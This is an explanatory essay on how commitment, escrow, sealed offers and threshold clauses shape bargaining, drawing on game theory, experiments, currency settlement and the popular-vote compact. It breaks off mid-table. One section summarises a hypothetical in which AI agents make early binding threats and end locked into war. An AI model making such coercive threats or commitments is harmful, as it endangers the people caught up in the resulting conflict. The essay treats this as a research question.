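# Human institutions for simultaneous and conditional commitment, and what they offer AI bargaining

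## Why does it pay to commit first, and what happens when both sides try?

Bargaining is how parties who would all gain from an agreement decide how to divide the gain. A buyer and a seller haggle over a house, a union and an employer over wages, two governments over the release of prisoners. Usually many deals would leave both sides better off than no deal, and the difficulty is choosing among them. Timing strongly affects which one they choose. A side can sometimes win by being the first to commit to a demand it cannot withdraw. It can also lose by being the first to lower its demand, hand over its goods or release its prisoners.

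People have built institutions to remove these pressures. In escrow, a third party holds money, goods or documents and releases them only when both sides have met agreed conditions. Sealed offers stay hidden until both are in. Enemies exchange prisoners at the same moment. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one side's last offer unchanged. An arbitration clause in a contract sends future disputes to a named procedure before anyone knows what they will be about. The theory behind these devices dates from the 1950s. AI systems that bargain with one another are a new application for it, particularly if code can enforce their commitments.

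### Commitment and credibility

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard account in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He studied how two sides divide a gain of fixed size, leaving aside how they find deals that make both richer. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and the seller would accept much less. Any price in between is better for both than no sale. But at any such price, at least one of them would have accepted a worse one, and the other knows it, so there is no natural place to stop bargaining. One side concedes when it comes to believe that the other will not.

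A commitment is a step that removes or penalises one's own later options, so that others must take it as fixed. It is credible when others have good reason to think the committed party will stick to it. The paradox, as Schelling put it, is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

In his example, the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At any price between $16,000 and $20,000, the forfeit is now larger than his gain from the purchase, so he would rather walk away. He doesn't need to bluff about his limit, because the bet has made it real. The seller, who would still profit at $16,000, must accept that price or lose the sale.

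The trick can fail in two ways. If the seller cannot see or understand the commitment, the buyer gives up flexibility for nothing. The seller may also offer the third party who holds the bet a small sum to cancel it, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing. The seller then bargains with the third party instead of the buyer. The trick works best when the third party is hard to reach or has strong reasons never to renegotiate.

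Real negotiators seldom place bets, but Schelling found them using the same tactic in other forms. Union leaders stir up their members until the leaders could not accept a low wage even if they wanted to. A government sends negotiators whose limits the legislature has fixed by law. A firm refuses a customer a discount by arguing that every other customer would then ask for one. Schelling had seen such tactics first-hand. In a short 1993 memoir, he recalled five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations between having the idea and writing it down.

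### The game of Chicken

Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, usually present the problem as a game called Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. Each would most like to drive straight while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash. In the illustrative numbers below, higher is better, and driver A's result comes first in each cell.

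| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| A drives straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to swerve, A does better by driving straight (3 against 2). If A expects B to drive straight, A does better by swerving (1 against 0). The same holds for B. The two outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other drives straight are therefore stable, meaning that neither driver would want to change course alone. Each driver prefers the outcome in which the other swerves, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which of the two will occur.

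A can gain by committing first. Suppose A speeds up until the car can no longer stop or turn, and B sees this. This removes the upper row, where A swerves, and leaves B to choose between 1 for swerving and 0 for going straight. B swerves, and A gets 3 because it gave up the option to swerve.

In Schelling's imaginary society, the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely and everyone knows it, so the first person to name a price with those words wins. The other side accepts because something is better than nothing. Schelling then supposed that the parties bargain by letter, and that a letter binds its writer on signing, before the other side has read it. Their letters can now cross in the post, with the buyer bound to pay at most $16,000 and the seller bound to accept no less than $19,000. No sale follows, although both would have gained from one. Game theorists now call this a commitment race,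 in which each side hurries to commit before the other, risking that both lock in incompatible demands.

After such a clash, both sides would like to undo their commitments. They disagree about how, because one way leads to $16,000 and another to $19,000, and each side would lose something by being the one to retreat. Schelling concluded that they may be unable to cooperate even on this. They lack a fallback, a settled answer to what happens if their offers or commitments are incompatible.

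### Two pressures that pull in opposite directions

In the crossing-letters story, each side hurries because going first brings a gain. In other situations going first brings a loss, so each side waits. An institution that relieves one of these first-mover pressures may not help with the other.

Bargainers rush to commit because the first to lock in a demand leaves the other to choose between a poor deal and no deal.

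Each side hangs back for two reasons, and the first is the information a concession gives away. A side that lowers its demand moves closer to the opponent's position, and it also gives the opponent reason to think that it was never firm and will lower its demand again. In Schelling's account, even proposing to talk can weaken a side's position, because it may look like eagerness. Both sides may wait for years even if each is privately willing to meet in the middle.

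The other source is the danger of delivering and getting nothing back. Suppose two people agree that each will give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does. Once one has paid, the other has what he wanted and is tempted to keep his money. Each can foresee this, so neither pays first. Schelling's remedy was to divide the payments. If the two take turns paying ten instalments of $100,000 each, neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and the remaining ones give both a reason to continue. Whoever pays last is still tempted to keep the final instalment, though only a tenth of the money is then at stake. The remedy also fails for things that can't be divided, such as a single prisoner.

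The Red Cross pledge is a conditional commitment, one that binds only if a stated event occurs, usually a matching commitment by the other side. Conditional commitments can achieve outcomes that unconditional ones cannot. Schelling constructed a game in which a player gets the result he wants only by combining a promise to hold back if the other cooperates with a threat to harm them both if the other does not. He needs a way to bind himself because he would otherwise do the opposite in each case.

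Secrecy can ease one pressure while worsening the other. If nobody sees a concession until both sides have made one, nobody looks weak, and the reason for holding back goes away. But secrecy also makes it easier for both sides to commit to hard demands that conflict. The letters crossed because neither writer could see what the other had signed.

### What happens when commitments can fail

Schelling worked with examples, and later economists calculated how often both sides should be expected to commit to incompatible demands. In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) studied two negotiators who can each try to bind themselves, at a small cost, before they talk. Ellingsen and Miettinen looked for the outcomes that remain after repeatedly eliminating every choice that is worse than some other choice no matter what the opponent does.

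If attempts to commit never fail, three outcomes remain. In two of them, one side takes everything. A side that is sure the other will commit to demanding the whole pie gains nothing by committing too, so it saves the cost and gives in. In the third, neither side is sure what the other will do, and conflict is likely. A simplified version, in which each side either waits or commits to demanding everything, shows roughly how likely. If the pie is worth 1, committing costs 0.01, and two sides who both wait split the pie evenly, then each side is indifferent between the two choices only when the other commits with probability 0.98. Both sides therefore commit about 96% of the time.

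An attempt to commit may fail. A union leader's supporters may turn out to be less angry than hoped, or a negotiator's instructions may prove flexible. Suppose each side's attempt succeeds with some probability q below 1, independently of the other's. Ellingsen and Miettinen found that only one outcome then remains, in which both sides try to commit to the whole pie and end in conflict with probability q squared.

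The example uses q = 0.8 and a pie worth 1, which is split evenly if neither side is bound. It ignores the small cost of trying to commit. The table shows what happens when both sides try, first if a clash destroys the pie and then if a rule cancels clashing commitments and imposes an even split.

| Whose commitment succeeds | Probability | Shares of A and B if a clash destroys the pie | Shares of A and B if a clash leads to an even split |
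|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Only A's | 0.16 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Only B's | 0.16 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Expected share | | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Without the rule, each side can expect 0.16 from the cases in which it alone is bound and 0.02 from the rare case in which neither is, for a total of 0.18. On average, almost two thirds of the pie is lost. If both sides held back, each would get 0.5.

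Both sides try to commit, because each does better by trying, whatever the other does. If B waits, A gets 0.5 by waiting too and 0.9 by trying. If B tries, A gets 0.18 by trying and 0.10 by waiting, because a waiting A gets half the pie only when B's attempt fails, which happens one time in five. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen otherwise.

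If a rival tries to commit, a side gains q(1 − q)/2 by trying too, which is 0.08 here. That gain is zero at q = 1, so one side can give up when commitments are certain. At any lower q the gain is positive because the rival's attempt may fail, and both sides keep trying as long as the cost of trying is small enough. More dependable commitments then mean more conflict, with the probability of a clash rising from 0.25 at q = 0.5 to 0.64 at 0.8 and 0.81 at 0.9.

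Economists had generally assumed that two bargainers who know everything about each other will reach an efficient deal, and they attributed strikes and lawsuits to hidden information. Miettinen's (2022) survey, *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, pointed out that costly and uncertain commitments can make inefficient outcomes unavoidable even when neither side is hiding anything. If that is right, full disclosure will not always end a dispute.

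### Cancelling the clash, and starting again

The last column of the table shows the effect of a fallback rule under which clashing commitments lapse and the sides split the pie evenly. When both sides try to commit, each side's expected share rises from 0.18 to 0.5, and nothing is lost. The rule also strengthens the incentive to try, because a collision no longer destroys the pie and a side that alone succeeds in committing still takes everything. If B tries, A now gains 0.40 by trying too, up from 0.08.

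The rule saves the whole pie only if the even split is final. Suppose it instead cancels the clashing commitments and sends the parties back to bargain, free to commit again. With q still at 0.8, each new round has a 64 per cent chance of another clash. If every failed round costs a tenth of what remains, through legal fees or lost production, the two sides can together expect about 0.85 of the original pie. That is much better than 0.36, but it still wastes 15 per cent.

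In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments wear off at random, and a negotiator who is no longer bound can make a new one. The result is a war of attrition, in which both sides hold out and lose from the delay.

Repetition need not always do so much harm. In Dutta's (2023) *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, both sides announce demands and then, if the demands clash, decide whether to back down. A side that backs down takes a penalty that grows with the size of its retreat. If neither backs down, a new round begins. An extreme demand can fail here because it leaves the other side with too little reason to back down. Suppose B has asked for half the pie and the penalty equals the size of the retreat. If A asks for 0.6, B can back down, take 0.4, lose 0.1 to the penalty and keep 0.3. If A asks for 0.9, backing down would leave B with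 0.1 and a penalty of 0.4, so B stands firm.

Dutta found that bargainers who know each other well agree at once in this model. He represented familiarity by assuming that they never follow a plan both would rather drop and renegotiate. Without that assumption, some equilibria involve delay, with demands that start high and fall over time. Letting parties start over is therefore harmless if they can reliably drop a plan that hurts them both. Strangers or enemies may not be able to do this, so a rule for them should include a final answer to prevent delay.

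### What people did in the laboratory

These models assume that people use every advantage they have. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested that assumption with 288 students in Jena, Germany. Pairs divided 12 euros in whole-euro amounts. The proposer made one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the responder accepted or refused it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. Each student played 16 rounds, always against someone new.

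The experiment had three versions. The first was the plain game, known as the ultimatum game. In the second, the responder could first bind herself to refuse anything below a stated amount, and the proposer saw that amount before making an offer. In the third, both could bind themselves at the same time, and each then learned what the other had done. Commitments never failed, and nobody could take one back.

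In theory, if both players are purely selfish, the proposer in the plain game should take everything, because the responder is no worse off accepting. A responder who can commit should demand 10, leaving the proposer the 2 he would get anyway. When both can commit, many pairs of matching demands are stable. But a proposer who is at all unsure what the responder will demand does best not to commit, because he can then see the demand, offer exactly that and keep the rest. The responder should therefore again end up with 10.

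Nobody demanded 10. Responders who could commit asked for about 6.4 euros on average, close to half. They earned about 1.24 euros more per round than responders in the plain game, but the power to commit did not reverse the two sides' positions. Proposers also committed to half, although the theory predicted that they would not commit. By the late rounds of the version with simultaneous commitments, almost every demand on both sides was 5 or 6 euros, and hardly any pair failed to agree.

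In the plain game, proposers kept making greedy offers and responders kept rejecting them. By the last round, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely when only the responder could commit than in the plain game, and 26 points more likely when both could. The late rounds were almost fully efficient in both versions with commitment.

Chlaß and Miettinen considered several explanations. The two that fit the results best are that people repay restraint with restraint and that they care whether both sides have a fair range of options. A responder who asks for half protects herself against a mean offer and still leaves the proposer something worth having. A simpler process, learning from experience, probably contributed too. After a few rounds everyone could guess that the next stranger would ask for half, and half is the best demand to make against someone who does.

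The experiment is good evidence that simultaneous commitment need not end in disaster. It is weaker evidence against Ellingsen and Miettinen, whose result for a single outcome depends on commitments that sometimes fail. The students were dividing a sum of money with an obvious midpoint, and they had 16 chances to learn. Parties to a border dispute or a merger may not agree on what half would be, and they may get only one attempt. The results of an earlier experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy, which Chlaß and Miettinen describe, are closer to Schelling's prediction. A side did better when it bargained through a delegate whose incentives the opponent could see.

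### Taking turns

If clashes happen because parties commit without seeing each other's commitments, the parties could commit one after another. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2025) studies this for groups that must all consent. In their model, each member may declare, before every round, a minimum share it must receive in return for its vote, and the declaration becomes binding with a given probability. When everyone must agree, members demand too much and agreement comes late. Every other voting rule avoids this delay, even one that requires all votes but one, because the group can leave out a member who has asked for too much.

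Hang and Wen, in *On Unanimity Bargaining with Commitment* (2026), kept the requirement that all players agree and changed only the timing. A random draw sets the order in which players try to commit, and each sees which earlier attempts succeeded before making its own. Agreement is then immediate and nothing is wasted. The first player whose commitment succeeds in effect proposes the deal, and later players ask for no more than they could expect from waiting another round. Hang and Wen concluded that simultaneous timing, not unanimity, caused the delay.

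In the two-sided example with q = 0.8, consider what happens if A tries first while B watches. A succeeds with probability 0.8, and B then settles for what is left. If A fails, B tries. A can expect 0.82 of the pie and B 0.18, so none of it is lost. B could expect the same 0.18 when both tried at once, so the whole gain from taking turns goes to A.

But the division is very unequal, so both sides will want to be A. If speed decides who goes first, taking turns only moves the race to an earlier stage. The random draw prevents this race because each side can expect half before the draw, and neither can improve its chances by hurrying. Someone has to run the draw, and there must be a way to stop a player from committing out of turn.

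Such results also depend on the details of the game. *Sequential Commitment Games* (2017) examines a different procedure, in which players make voluntary and irreversible commitments in a set order before a game begins. For two players, there is an order that always leads to an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. With four players, that guarantee fails.

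The students' success with simultaneous commitments in the laboratory can be reconciled with the theory of taking turns, because in both cases each side had a good idea of the other's demand before fixing its own. Hang and Wen's players learn the other side's demand by watching. The students could predict one another's demands almost perfectly by the end, so it made little difference that they chose at the same time.

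### The commitment race among AI agents

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applied the problem to AI systems in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considered agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and give no weight to how a situation came about. Such an agent yields to any threat it believes and makes any threat it expects to work, so whoever commits first can largely control whoever commits later. Committing first here means that the other agent already knows of the commitment when it chooses, which has little to do with the order in time. Each agent would do better to think longer before committing, but each is under pressure to commit early. Kokotajlo imagined two advanced AI systems that both resolve early on to punish bullies. Each treats a demand for more than a fair share as bullying, but they use different formulas to calculate fair shares,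 and when they meet years later they are locked into war. He thought AI systems were more exposed to this problem than people are, because a system that can rewrite its own code can make drastic commitments at will and others can more easily believe them. He called his claims strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and later writers have disputed how hard the problem is. The post contains no formal model, but Ellingsen and Miettinen's result supports its central worry that agents who each act sensibly can bind themselves to demands that ruin them both.

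### Four features to look for

The institutions that people have built against these pressures combine four features in various ways.

Some institutions keep offers hidden until all are in. This protects the side that is willing to concede, since the opponent learns of the concession only after making an offer. Hiding the offers doesn't make them compatible, so these institutions also need a fallback for when they aren't.

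Some institutions use commitments that bind only if matched. If demands in the example with q = 0.8 bound their makers only when the two together fit within the pie, a demand for everything would bind only if the other side had asked for nothing. Rushing to make that demand would then have little point. The same condition helps with delivery, as in the Red Cross pledge, if something enforces it. It fails if a party can also bind itself unconditionally somewhere else.

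An outsider can hold the money or goods, which removes the danger of delivering first, or can make the final decision when the parties clash and cannot settle the matter themselves. The outsider must be hard to sway, or the parties will bargain with him as the seller did with the holder of the bet. Schelling imagined firms that would hold other people's commitments as a business and would succeed only through a reputation for never renegotiating.

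The last feature is that the parties agree to the rule before the dispute. Before anyone has committed, each side in the example expects 0.18 without a rule for clashes and 0.5 with one, so both have reason to sign. Once A is bound to demand the whole pie and B is not bound, A expects to get all of it, so no such rule could give A a reason to sign.

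## How do escrow and threshold clauses spare each side from delivering first?

Schelling's remedy for the danger of delivering first was to split the delivery into instalments, but a used car can't be delivered that way. If the buyer pays first, the seller may keep both the car and the money, and if the seller ships first, the buyer may never pay. Strangers in this position often use escrow.

### A sale through escrow

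The buyer and seller agree on a price of $8,000, a delivery date and a few days for the buyer to inspect the car. They give these terms to an escrow company. The buyer sends the company the money, and the seller ships the car only after the company confirms that the payment has arrived. If the buyer accepts the car, or lets the inspection period run out without objecting, the company pays the seller. If the car doesn't match the description, the buyer sends it back, and the company refunds the money once the seller has it. The buyer also gets a refund if no car arrives.

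An escrow holder can keep things other than money. In international trade, an exporter may give a bank the bill of lading, a shipping document that entitles whoever has it to collect the cargo. The bank gives it to the importer only in exchange for payment. A software company may deposit its source code with an agent, who passes it to a customer if the company goes out of business. Third countries have similarly held money while governments freed hostages.

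Suppose the car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and $6,000 to the seller. The table shows what each gains or loses, in dollars, compared with no sale, with the buyer's result first.

| Without escrow | Seller ships | Seller keeps the car |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 2,000, 2,000 | −8,000, 8,000 |
| Buyer doesn't pay | 10,000, −6,000 | 0, 0 |

Each side does better by holding back, whatever the other does, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. Courts and reputations keep many people honest, and a buyer who trusts the seller enough will pay first. But he stands to gain $2,000 and lose $8,000, so paying first makes sense only if he thinks the seller is more than 80 per cent likely to ship. A seller who ships first needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that the buyer will pay.

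In escrow, both sides hand what they owe to a reliable third party, who completes the exchange if both have done so and otherwise returns everything.

| With escrow | Seller deposits the car | Seller keeps the car |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer deposits the money | 2,000, 2,000 | 0, 0 |
| Buyer keeps the money | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A deposit is a conditional commitment because it becomes a payment only if the other side also performs. Neither side can lose by making one, and each gains $2,000 if the other does the same. It doesn't matter who deposits first, because a buyer who deposits on Monday can get the money back if the seller has done nothing by Friday. If the holder charges each depositor a $100 fee in advance, the buyer breaks even on average with only a 5 per cent chance that the seller will take part.

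### Currency trades and the Herstatt failure

Banks that trade currencies face the same problem with far larger sums. In a trade of German marks for dollars in the 1970s, one bank paid marks in Frankfurt, and the other paid dollars in New York some hours later. On 26 June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt at 3.30 in the afternoon, while banks in New York were still open. Several banks had already paid Herstatt their marks. The bank that handled Herstatt's dollar payments in New York then stopped them, so the banks that had paid marks stood to lose the full value of their trades.

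Herstatt was only the 35th largest bank in Germany, but its failure disrupted payments in several countries. *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (Norman, 2015) uses Bank of England records to show how other banks reacted. Banks in New York held back outgoing payments until the accounts concerned had enough money in them, and payment clearing ran until one in the morning on two or three consecutive days. The New York clearing house then allowed banks to recall a payment until the following morning. Some banks in continental Europe tried to send sterling to London on the condition that they could take it back if the matching dollars did not arrive in New York. The London clearing banks refused such orders. Charterhouse Japhet, a London bank, complained that foreign banks wanted it to provide cover until they had received their side of a trade, and it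 refused as well.

Each bank was trying to protect itself by making someone else go first. A payment the sender could recall protected the sender, but the recipient couldn't rely on it. To protect both banks, someone had to control both payments.

CLS Bank has settled currency trades by a method called payment versus payment since 2002. *How CLS works* (2008), from the Bank for International Settlements, follows a single trade of yen for dollars. Each bank pays CLS the currency it is selling, and CLS pays out the currency it has bought only if its own payment has arrived. If the bank selling yen fails before it pays, CLS swaps the other bank's dollars for yen with a standby lender in Tokyo and delivers the yen, rather than just returning the dollars. The surviving bank gets the currency it was counting on, which it may already owe to someone else. The standby credit is limited, so in a large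 enough failure some banks could still be short of a currency they need.

The bank CLS settled an average of $8.11 trillion a day in 2025 and a record $22.9 trillion on 17 December, according to its *Annual Report & Consolidated Accounts* for that year. These figures count both sides of each trade. The trades themselves are worth much less. They came to $2.66 trillion a day in July 2026, about 15 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *July FX Volumes Beat 2025 Levels Across CLS, Cboe and CME* (Chepkova, 2026).

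Many trades still settle in other ways. *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (Conway, Drehmann, Lovell and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of dealers in 49 jurisdictions, which covered an average of $14.2 trillion in payments a day in April 2025.

| How the payments settled | Daily average, $ trillion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Payment versus payment, through CLS or a similar system | 5.2 | 36% |
| Between parts of the same banking group | 5.0 | 35% |
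| After netting, in which two parties offset their trades and pay only the difference | 2.2 | 15% |
| Through accounts where the dealer controls the timing | 0.5 | 3% |
| Separately and in full, with no protection | 1.4 | 10% |

Only payment versus payment removes the risk of paying and getting nothing back. The three methods below it in the table reduce that risk. Control over timing favors the dealer, because the customer must pay or put up collateral first.

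Excluding payments within banking groups, the unprotected share fell from 32 per cent in 2006 to 15 per cent in 2025. The market grew so much that the unprotected amount still rose slightly, from about $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion a day. Most of the fall in the share came from netting, which rose from 12 to 23 per cent, while payment versus payment rose only from 54 to 56 per cent.

About a quarter of the unprotected payments could have gone through a payment-versus-payment system. Conway and colleagues mention missed deadlines and tight payment schedules as possible reasons why these payments did not. For the rest, the most common obstacle, affecting 57 per cent by value, was that the other party had no access to such a system. Some currencies and some kinds of trade, such as those that must settle on the same day, were not eligible.

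Payment versus payment also removes the reason for the 1974 freeze, because a bank gains no safety by waiting if it knows its money won't leave without the matching payment. Where payments are sent separately, banks can start to delay them again. Norman points to delays in CHAPS, the main British system for large sterling payments, in the days before the government rescued the Royal Bank of Scotland in October 2008.

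### Deposits that a cheat forfeits

An escrow holder can't take custody of some things people promise, such as the honest conduct an investor wants from a money manager. The manager can instead deposit something of his own, which he loses if he cheats. Like the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example, the deposit penalises one of his own later choices.

Bracht and Feltovich (2007), in *Efficiency in the trust game*, tested this on students, mainly from University College London and Exeter. An investor could keep 2 units of money or invest them. If invested, they grew to 8 units and went to a second player, the allocator, who could split them evenly or keep them all. A purely selfish allocator would keep all 8, so an investor who expected this would not invest, and both would miss the chance to get 4 each.

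In one version, the allocator could first place 0, 3 or 6 units in escrow. He got the deposit back unless he kept all the proceeds of an investment. Keeping everything brings 4 units more than splitting, so only a deposit of 6 makes splitting the better choice. The table gives the results over ten rounds, with the allocator's average earnings calculated from Bracht and Feltovich's published counts.

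| Deposit | How often allocators chose it | Investors who then invested | Allocators who then split | Allocator's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12% | 1 of 3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 14% | 23% | 3 of 8 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 76% | 92% | 97% | 3.6 |

In a control group with no escrow, investors invested 40 per cent of the time and allocators split 41 per cent of the time. The high deposit therefore made a very large difference, and allocators who made it earned more. Even so, allocators chose not to make it in about a quarter of cases. When a computer imposed the deposit of 6, investors always invested and allocators split 95 per cent of the time. The size of the penalty evidently mattered more than any goodwill an allocator might show by volunteering for it.

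A deposit that was too small did some harm. In another version, allocators could deposit at most 3, and investors seem to have read a deposit of 3 as a sign of good faith. They invested after 59 per cent of these deposits, but only 39 per cent of the allocators they trusted then split. Those investors got back about 1.6 units on average, less than the 2 they started with. By the last round, none of the allocators in this version were splitting.

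In the experiment, forfeited deposits disappeared, so a cheated investor received no compensation and had only the deterrent for protection. Paying the forfeited deposit to the victim can fix this. A harder problem is that the deposit must be larger than the gain from cheating, and an honest person may not have that much. The experiment's deposit of 6 units was more than the 4 units an honest allocator could earn in a round.

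### Promises that bind only when enough others join

Escrow suits an exchange between two parties. When many parties must act together, each may fear being the only one to act. A threshold clause addresses this by making each party's promise binding only when enough others have made it too.

Suppose ten factories pollute a lake. Cleaning up its own waste costs a factory 5, and each clean-up is worth 1 to every factory. A factory that cleans up alone loses 4, but if all ten do it, each gains 5. Under a contract that binds nobody until all ten have signed, a factory can sign early without risking a loss, and if any factory refuses, none of them gains anything. But the contract also gives every factory a veto, so the last to sign may demand payment. Miettinen and Vanberg found a similar problem in groups that need everyone's consent.

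A lower threshold removes the veto but rewards factories that stay out. If the contract takes effect with six signatures, each of the six signers gains 1, while each of the four outsiders gains 6 because it benefits from six clean-ups without paying for one. Every factory would rather be an outsider, so all ten may wait for others to sign.

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact contains a well-known threshold clause. A candidate for US president needs the votes of 270 of the country's 538 electors to win. Nearly every state awards all its electors to the candidate who won the most votes in that state, so a candidate can become president with fewer votes nationwide than an opponent. States that join the compact promise their electors to the winner of the national popular vote. A state that did this alone might give its electors to a candidate its own voters had rejected, and the loser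 of the national vote could still become president.

Under the compact, the promise takes effect only when the member states together have a majority of the electors. From then on the members decide the election, and no other state can block them. The states must also adopt the text in substantially the same form, which makes it hard for a late joiner to demand better terms. The compact governs an election only if it is in effect on 20 July of that year, according to National Popular Vote's published text.

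Virginia became the latest state to join the compact in April 2026 (Lopez, 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners become*). By early November the members were 18 states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes, 48 short of the threshold, according to National Popular Vote (2026), the group that campaigns for the compact. The group also noted that the November elections had given Democrats full control of government in Pennsylvania (19 votes), Michigan (15), Arizona (11), Wisconsin (10) and Nevada (6). If no other states join, supporters would need 48 of those 61 votes, which means winning both Pennsylvania and Michigan and at least two of the other three.

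Democratic control makes this possible but doesn't guarantee that any of the five will join. PBS News' *Farewell to the electoral college?* (2026) described the 18 member states as run by Democrats. A threshold clause makes it safe to join early, but it doesn't give states whose leaders prefer the present system a reason to join.

Unlike a buyer who uses escrow, a state that joins the compact hands nothing over. Under the version in the Vermont General Assembly's *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote*, any member may withdraw, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a presidential term has no effect until the next president or vice president has qualified for office. Presidential terms end on 20 January, so a state can leave freely until around 20 July, even if the compact has already reached 270 electoral votes.

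The threshold gives the remaining members some protection against this. If Pennsylvania, Michigan, Arizona and Nevada all joined, the total would be 273, and the departure of any state with four or more votes would bring it below 270. If that happened before 20 July, the compact would not govern that year's election, and the other members would go back to their own rules rather than stay bound without enough votes.

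The greater danger comes after 20 July, when a state may see that its promise will help elect a candidate its leaders oppose. National Popular Vote's *Myth about Withdrawing from the Compact* argues that the compact is a binding contract and that the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. National Popular Vote also reports that opponents intend to argue in court that the compact needs the consent of Congress. The members would thus depend on judges to enforce the promise during an election, whereas an escrow company already holds the money and doesn't need to sue for it.

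Some crowdfunding sites take backers' card details in advance and charge the cards only if pledges reach the target.

### Where escrow fails

In the car sale, the buyer no longer has to trust the seller, but he does have to trust the holder. If the holder runs off with the $8,000, the buyer loses as much as he would have lost to a dishonest seller, so he needs to be more than 80 per cent sure of the holder, as he did of the seller without escrow. Escrow helps only if the holder is more trustworthy than the seller, for instance because it has a licence and many other customers to lose. Swindlers exploit buyers' trust in the holder by setting up fake escrow websites and steering buyers to them.

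An honest holder can also go bankrupt. If it has mixed customers' deposits with its own funds, its creditors may have a claim on those deposits, so careful holders keep them in separate accounts. CLS is so large that its failure would hit much of the currency market at once, which is why the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and other central banks oversee it. Conway and colleagues report that some companies are developing software that settles a trade only if both parties pay.

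Even a perfect holder can act only on what it can check. A bank can see whether a payment has arrived, which is one reason escrow works well for currencies. A hidden fault in a car or bad advice from a consultant is much harder to detect. If the holder pays on proof of delivery, the seller can ship a worthless car and collect the money, so the buyer is in effect paying first again. If the holder pays only when the buyer approves, the buyer can keep a good car and withhold approval, so the seller is in effect delivering first. Requiring the buyer to return the car before getting a refund helps, but a client can't return advice they have already read. Some escrow contracts require both sides to sign before the holder releases anything. Either side can then refuse to sign until the other offers better terms, so the contract needs a fallback, such as a judge or an arbitrator who can order the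 release.

Fees matter most for small trades. A $15 charge would rule out escrow for a $20 book but would hardly matter for a car. At the other extreme, CLS's revenue in 2025 was £370.1 million, which would be less than 20 pence per million dollars settled even if all of it had come from settlement. CLS members also have to raise the money for their payments on time, and a buyer who uses escrow can't spend the deposit while waiting for the goods.

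Escrow also leaves the price to the parties. Any price between $6,000 and $10,000 gives both sides a reason to deposit, so each can still profit by committing early to a favourable one, such as $9,500 for the seller or $6,500 for the buyer. A settlement escrow, which holds secret offers instead of property, addresses this contest over price. Ordinary escrow may make a hard demand more likely to succeed. Without it, a buyer who had to pay $9,500 in advance would need to be more than 95 per cent sure that the seller would deliver, compared with 80 per cent at $8,000, so a seller who asked for $9,500 would lose some cautious buyers. A holder whom everyone trusts removes the risk of non-delivery, and with it the seller's reason to ask for less.

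## How do sealed offers let neither side concede first?

Most lawsuits settle before trial, but often only after both sides have spent heavily on lawyers. Both may want to settle from the start but avoid raising the subject. Attorneys report that they often resist proposing a settlement first because they fear it will signal a weak case (Gertner and Miller, *Settlement Escrows*, 1994).

The fear of conceding first is reasonable. Suppose an injured plaintiff knows better than the defendant how badly she was hurt. If she offers to settle for little, he concludes that a court would award little, and he lowers the amount he is willing to pay. Gertner and Miller contrasted this with wage bargaining. A worker who admits she has no other job offer weakens her position, but her work is worth as much to the employer as before. In a lawsuit, both sides base their figures on the same likely verdict,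 so what one side admits changes what the other will pay or accept.

A defendant has further reasons to keep quiet. If he offers a serious sum, the plaintiff will probably not drop the case, and she may search his records harder for evidence. The first figure named also tends to anchor later talks, and people value a concession less because an opponent made it.

### The settlement escrow

Gertner and Miller proposed a settlement escrow, in which a neutral agent, such as a court clerk, accepts secret cash offers from both sides. If the defendant offers at least as much as the plaintiff demands, the case settles at the midpoint, so an offer of $50,000 and a demand of $40,000 would produce a settlement of $45,000. Otherwise, the agent announces only that there is no settlement. Neither side learns the other's figure, or even whether the other submitted one. The parties can negotiate in the usual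 way before and afterwards.

Gertner and Miller built a model to show why this helps. In this example, with illustrative figures, the plaintiff's damages are equally likely to be any amount from $20,000 to $120,000. Only she knows the amount, but both sides know that a court would award it in full. She can make a demand at the start. If the defendant refuses, each side spends $5,000 preparing the case, and he makes a final offer. If she refuses that, each spends another $10,000 on the trial.

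Without an escrow, plaintiffs with weak cases cannot settle early. Suppose those with damages of $40,000 or less openly made a modest demand. The defendant would then know that he could refuse, spend $5,000 and offer $30,000 at the end. Even a plaintiff with damages of $40,000 would have no reason to refuse that offer, since a trial would cost her $10,000. He therefore won't pay more than $35,000 at the start. But if she makes no demand, he will assume her damages are above $40,000 and offer her $50,000 at the end, which leaves her $45,000 after costs. She therefore won't accept less than $45,000 at the start, and they don't settle early.

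With an escrow, she and the defendant can both submit $45,000. If he submits nothing, he never learns that she would have taken so little, so he can't use it against her. The table gives average results for each group of plaintiffs, in thousands of dollars, including legal costs.

| Plaintiff's damages | Share of cases | Defendant's cost without escrow | Defendant's cost with escrow | Plaintiff keeps without escrow | Plaintiff keeps with escrow |
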